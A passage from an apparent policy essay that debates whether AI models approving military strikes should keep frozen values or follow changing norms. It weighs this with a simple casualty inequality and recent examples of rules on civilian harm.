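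A model might also learn the reasons for verdicts if officers record them. For example, an officer might reject a strike because "the bomb would destroy the house next door". If the army later gets a smaller bomb, a model that had learned this reason could approve strikes on that street that would now spare the neighbours, while one that had learned only the verdicts might keep rejecting them. Developers could test whether a model has learned the reasons by giving it pairs of cases that look alike but differ in whether the recorded reason applies.

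If this worked, the model's answers would change with the facts while its values stayed fixed, which both sides could welcome. They would still disagree about changes in the values themselves, such as how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Weighing deaths against advantage may also be the hardest part for a model to learn, as Arbel's experiments with language models suggested.

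The remaining disagreement is mainly about history. Supporters of freezing have to show that military norms change more often under pressure, such as fear, revenge or a demand for quick results, than because of reasons, such as new evidence or a better argument. Supporters of living judgment have to show the opposite. They would also need to count the lives at stake, because a few large changes can matter more than many small ones. In a simple case where every change made under pressure loosens the rules and every reasoned change tightens them, freezing saves lives if

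p × L > (1 − p) × T,

where p is the share of changes made under pressure, L is the average number of deaths such a change causes, and T is the average number that a reasoned change prevents. If seven changes in ten come from pressure and cause 100 deaths each, while the other three prevent 300 each, freezing avoids 700 deaths but allows 900. Applying the stricter of the old and new limits would avoid the 700 without allowing the 900. Its cost would come from blocking justified loosening, which this simple case leaves out.

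Real changes are harder to classify. The American action plan of 2022 grew out of a review of civilian casualties, so it looks like a response to reasons. The Israeli army issued its order on October 7, the day of the attack, and partly tightened it the next month, which suggests haste. But the army could answer that the threat had changed, which is also a reason. Many decisions probably involve both reasons and haste.

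Historians could make some progress by asking whether commanders reviewed evidence before each change, kept the new rule after the crisis had passed, and were willing to defend it in public. None of these answers is conclusive, because commanders can order a review to justify a decision they have already made, and armies sometimes keep bad rules out of habit.
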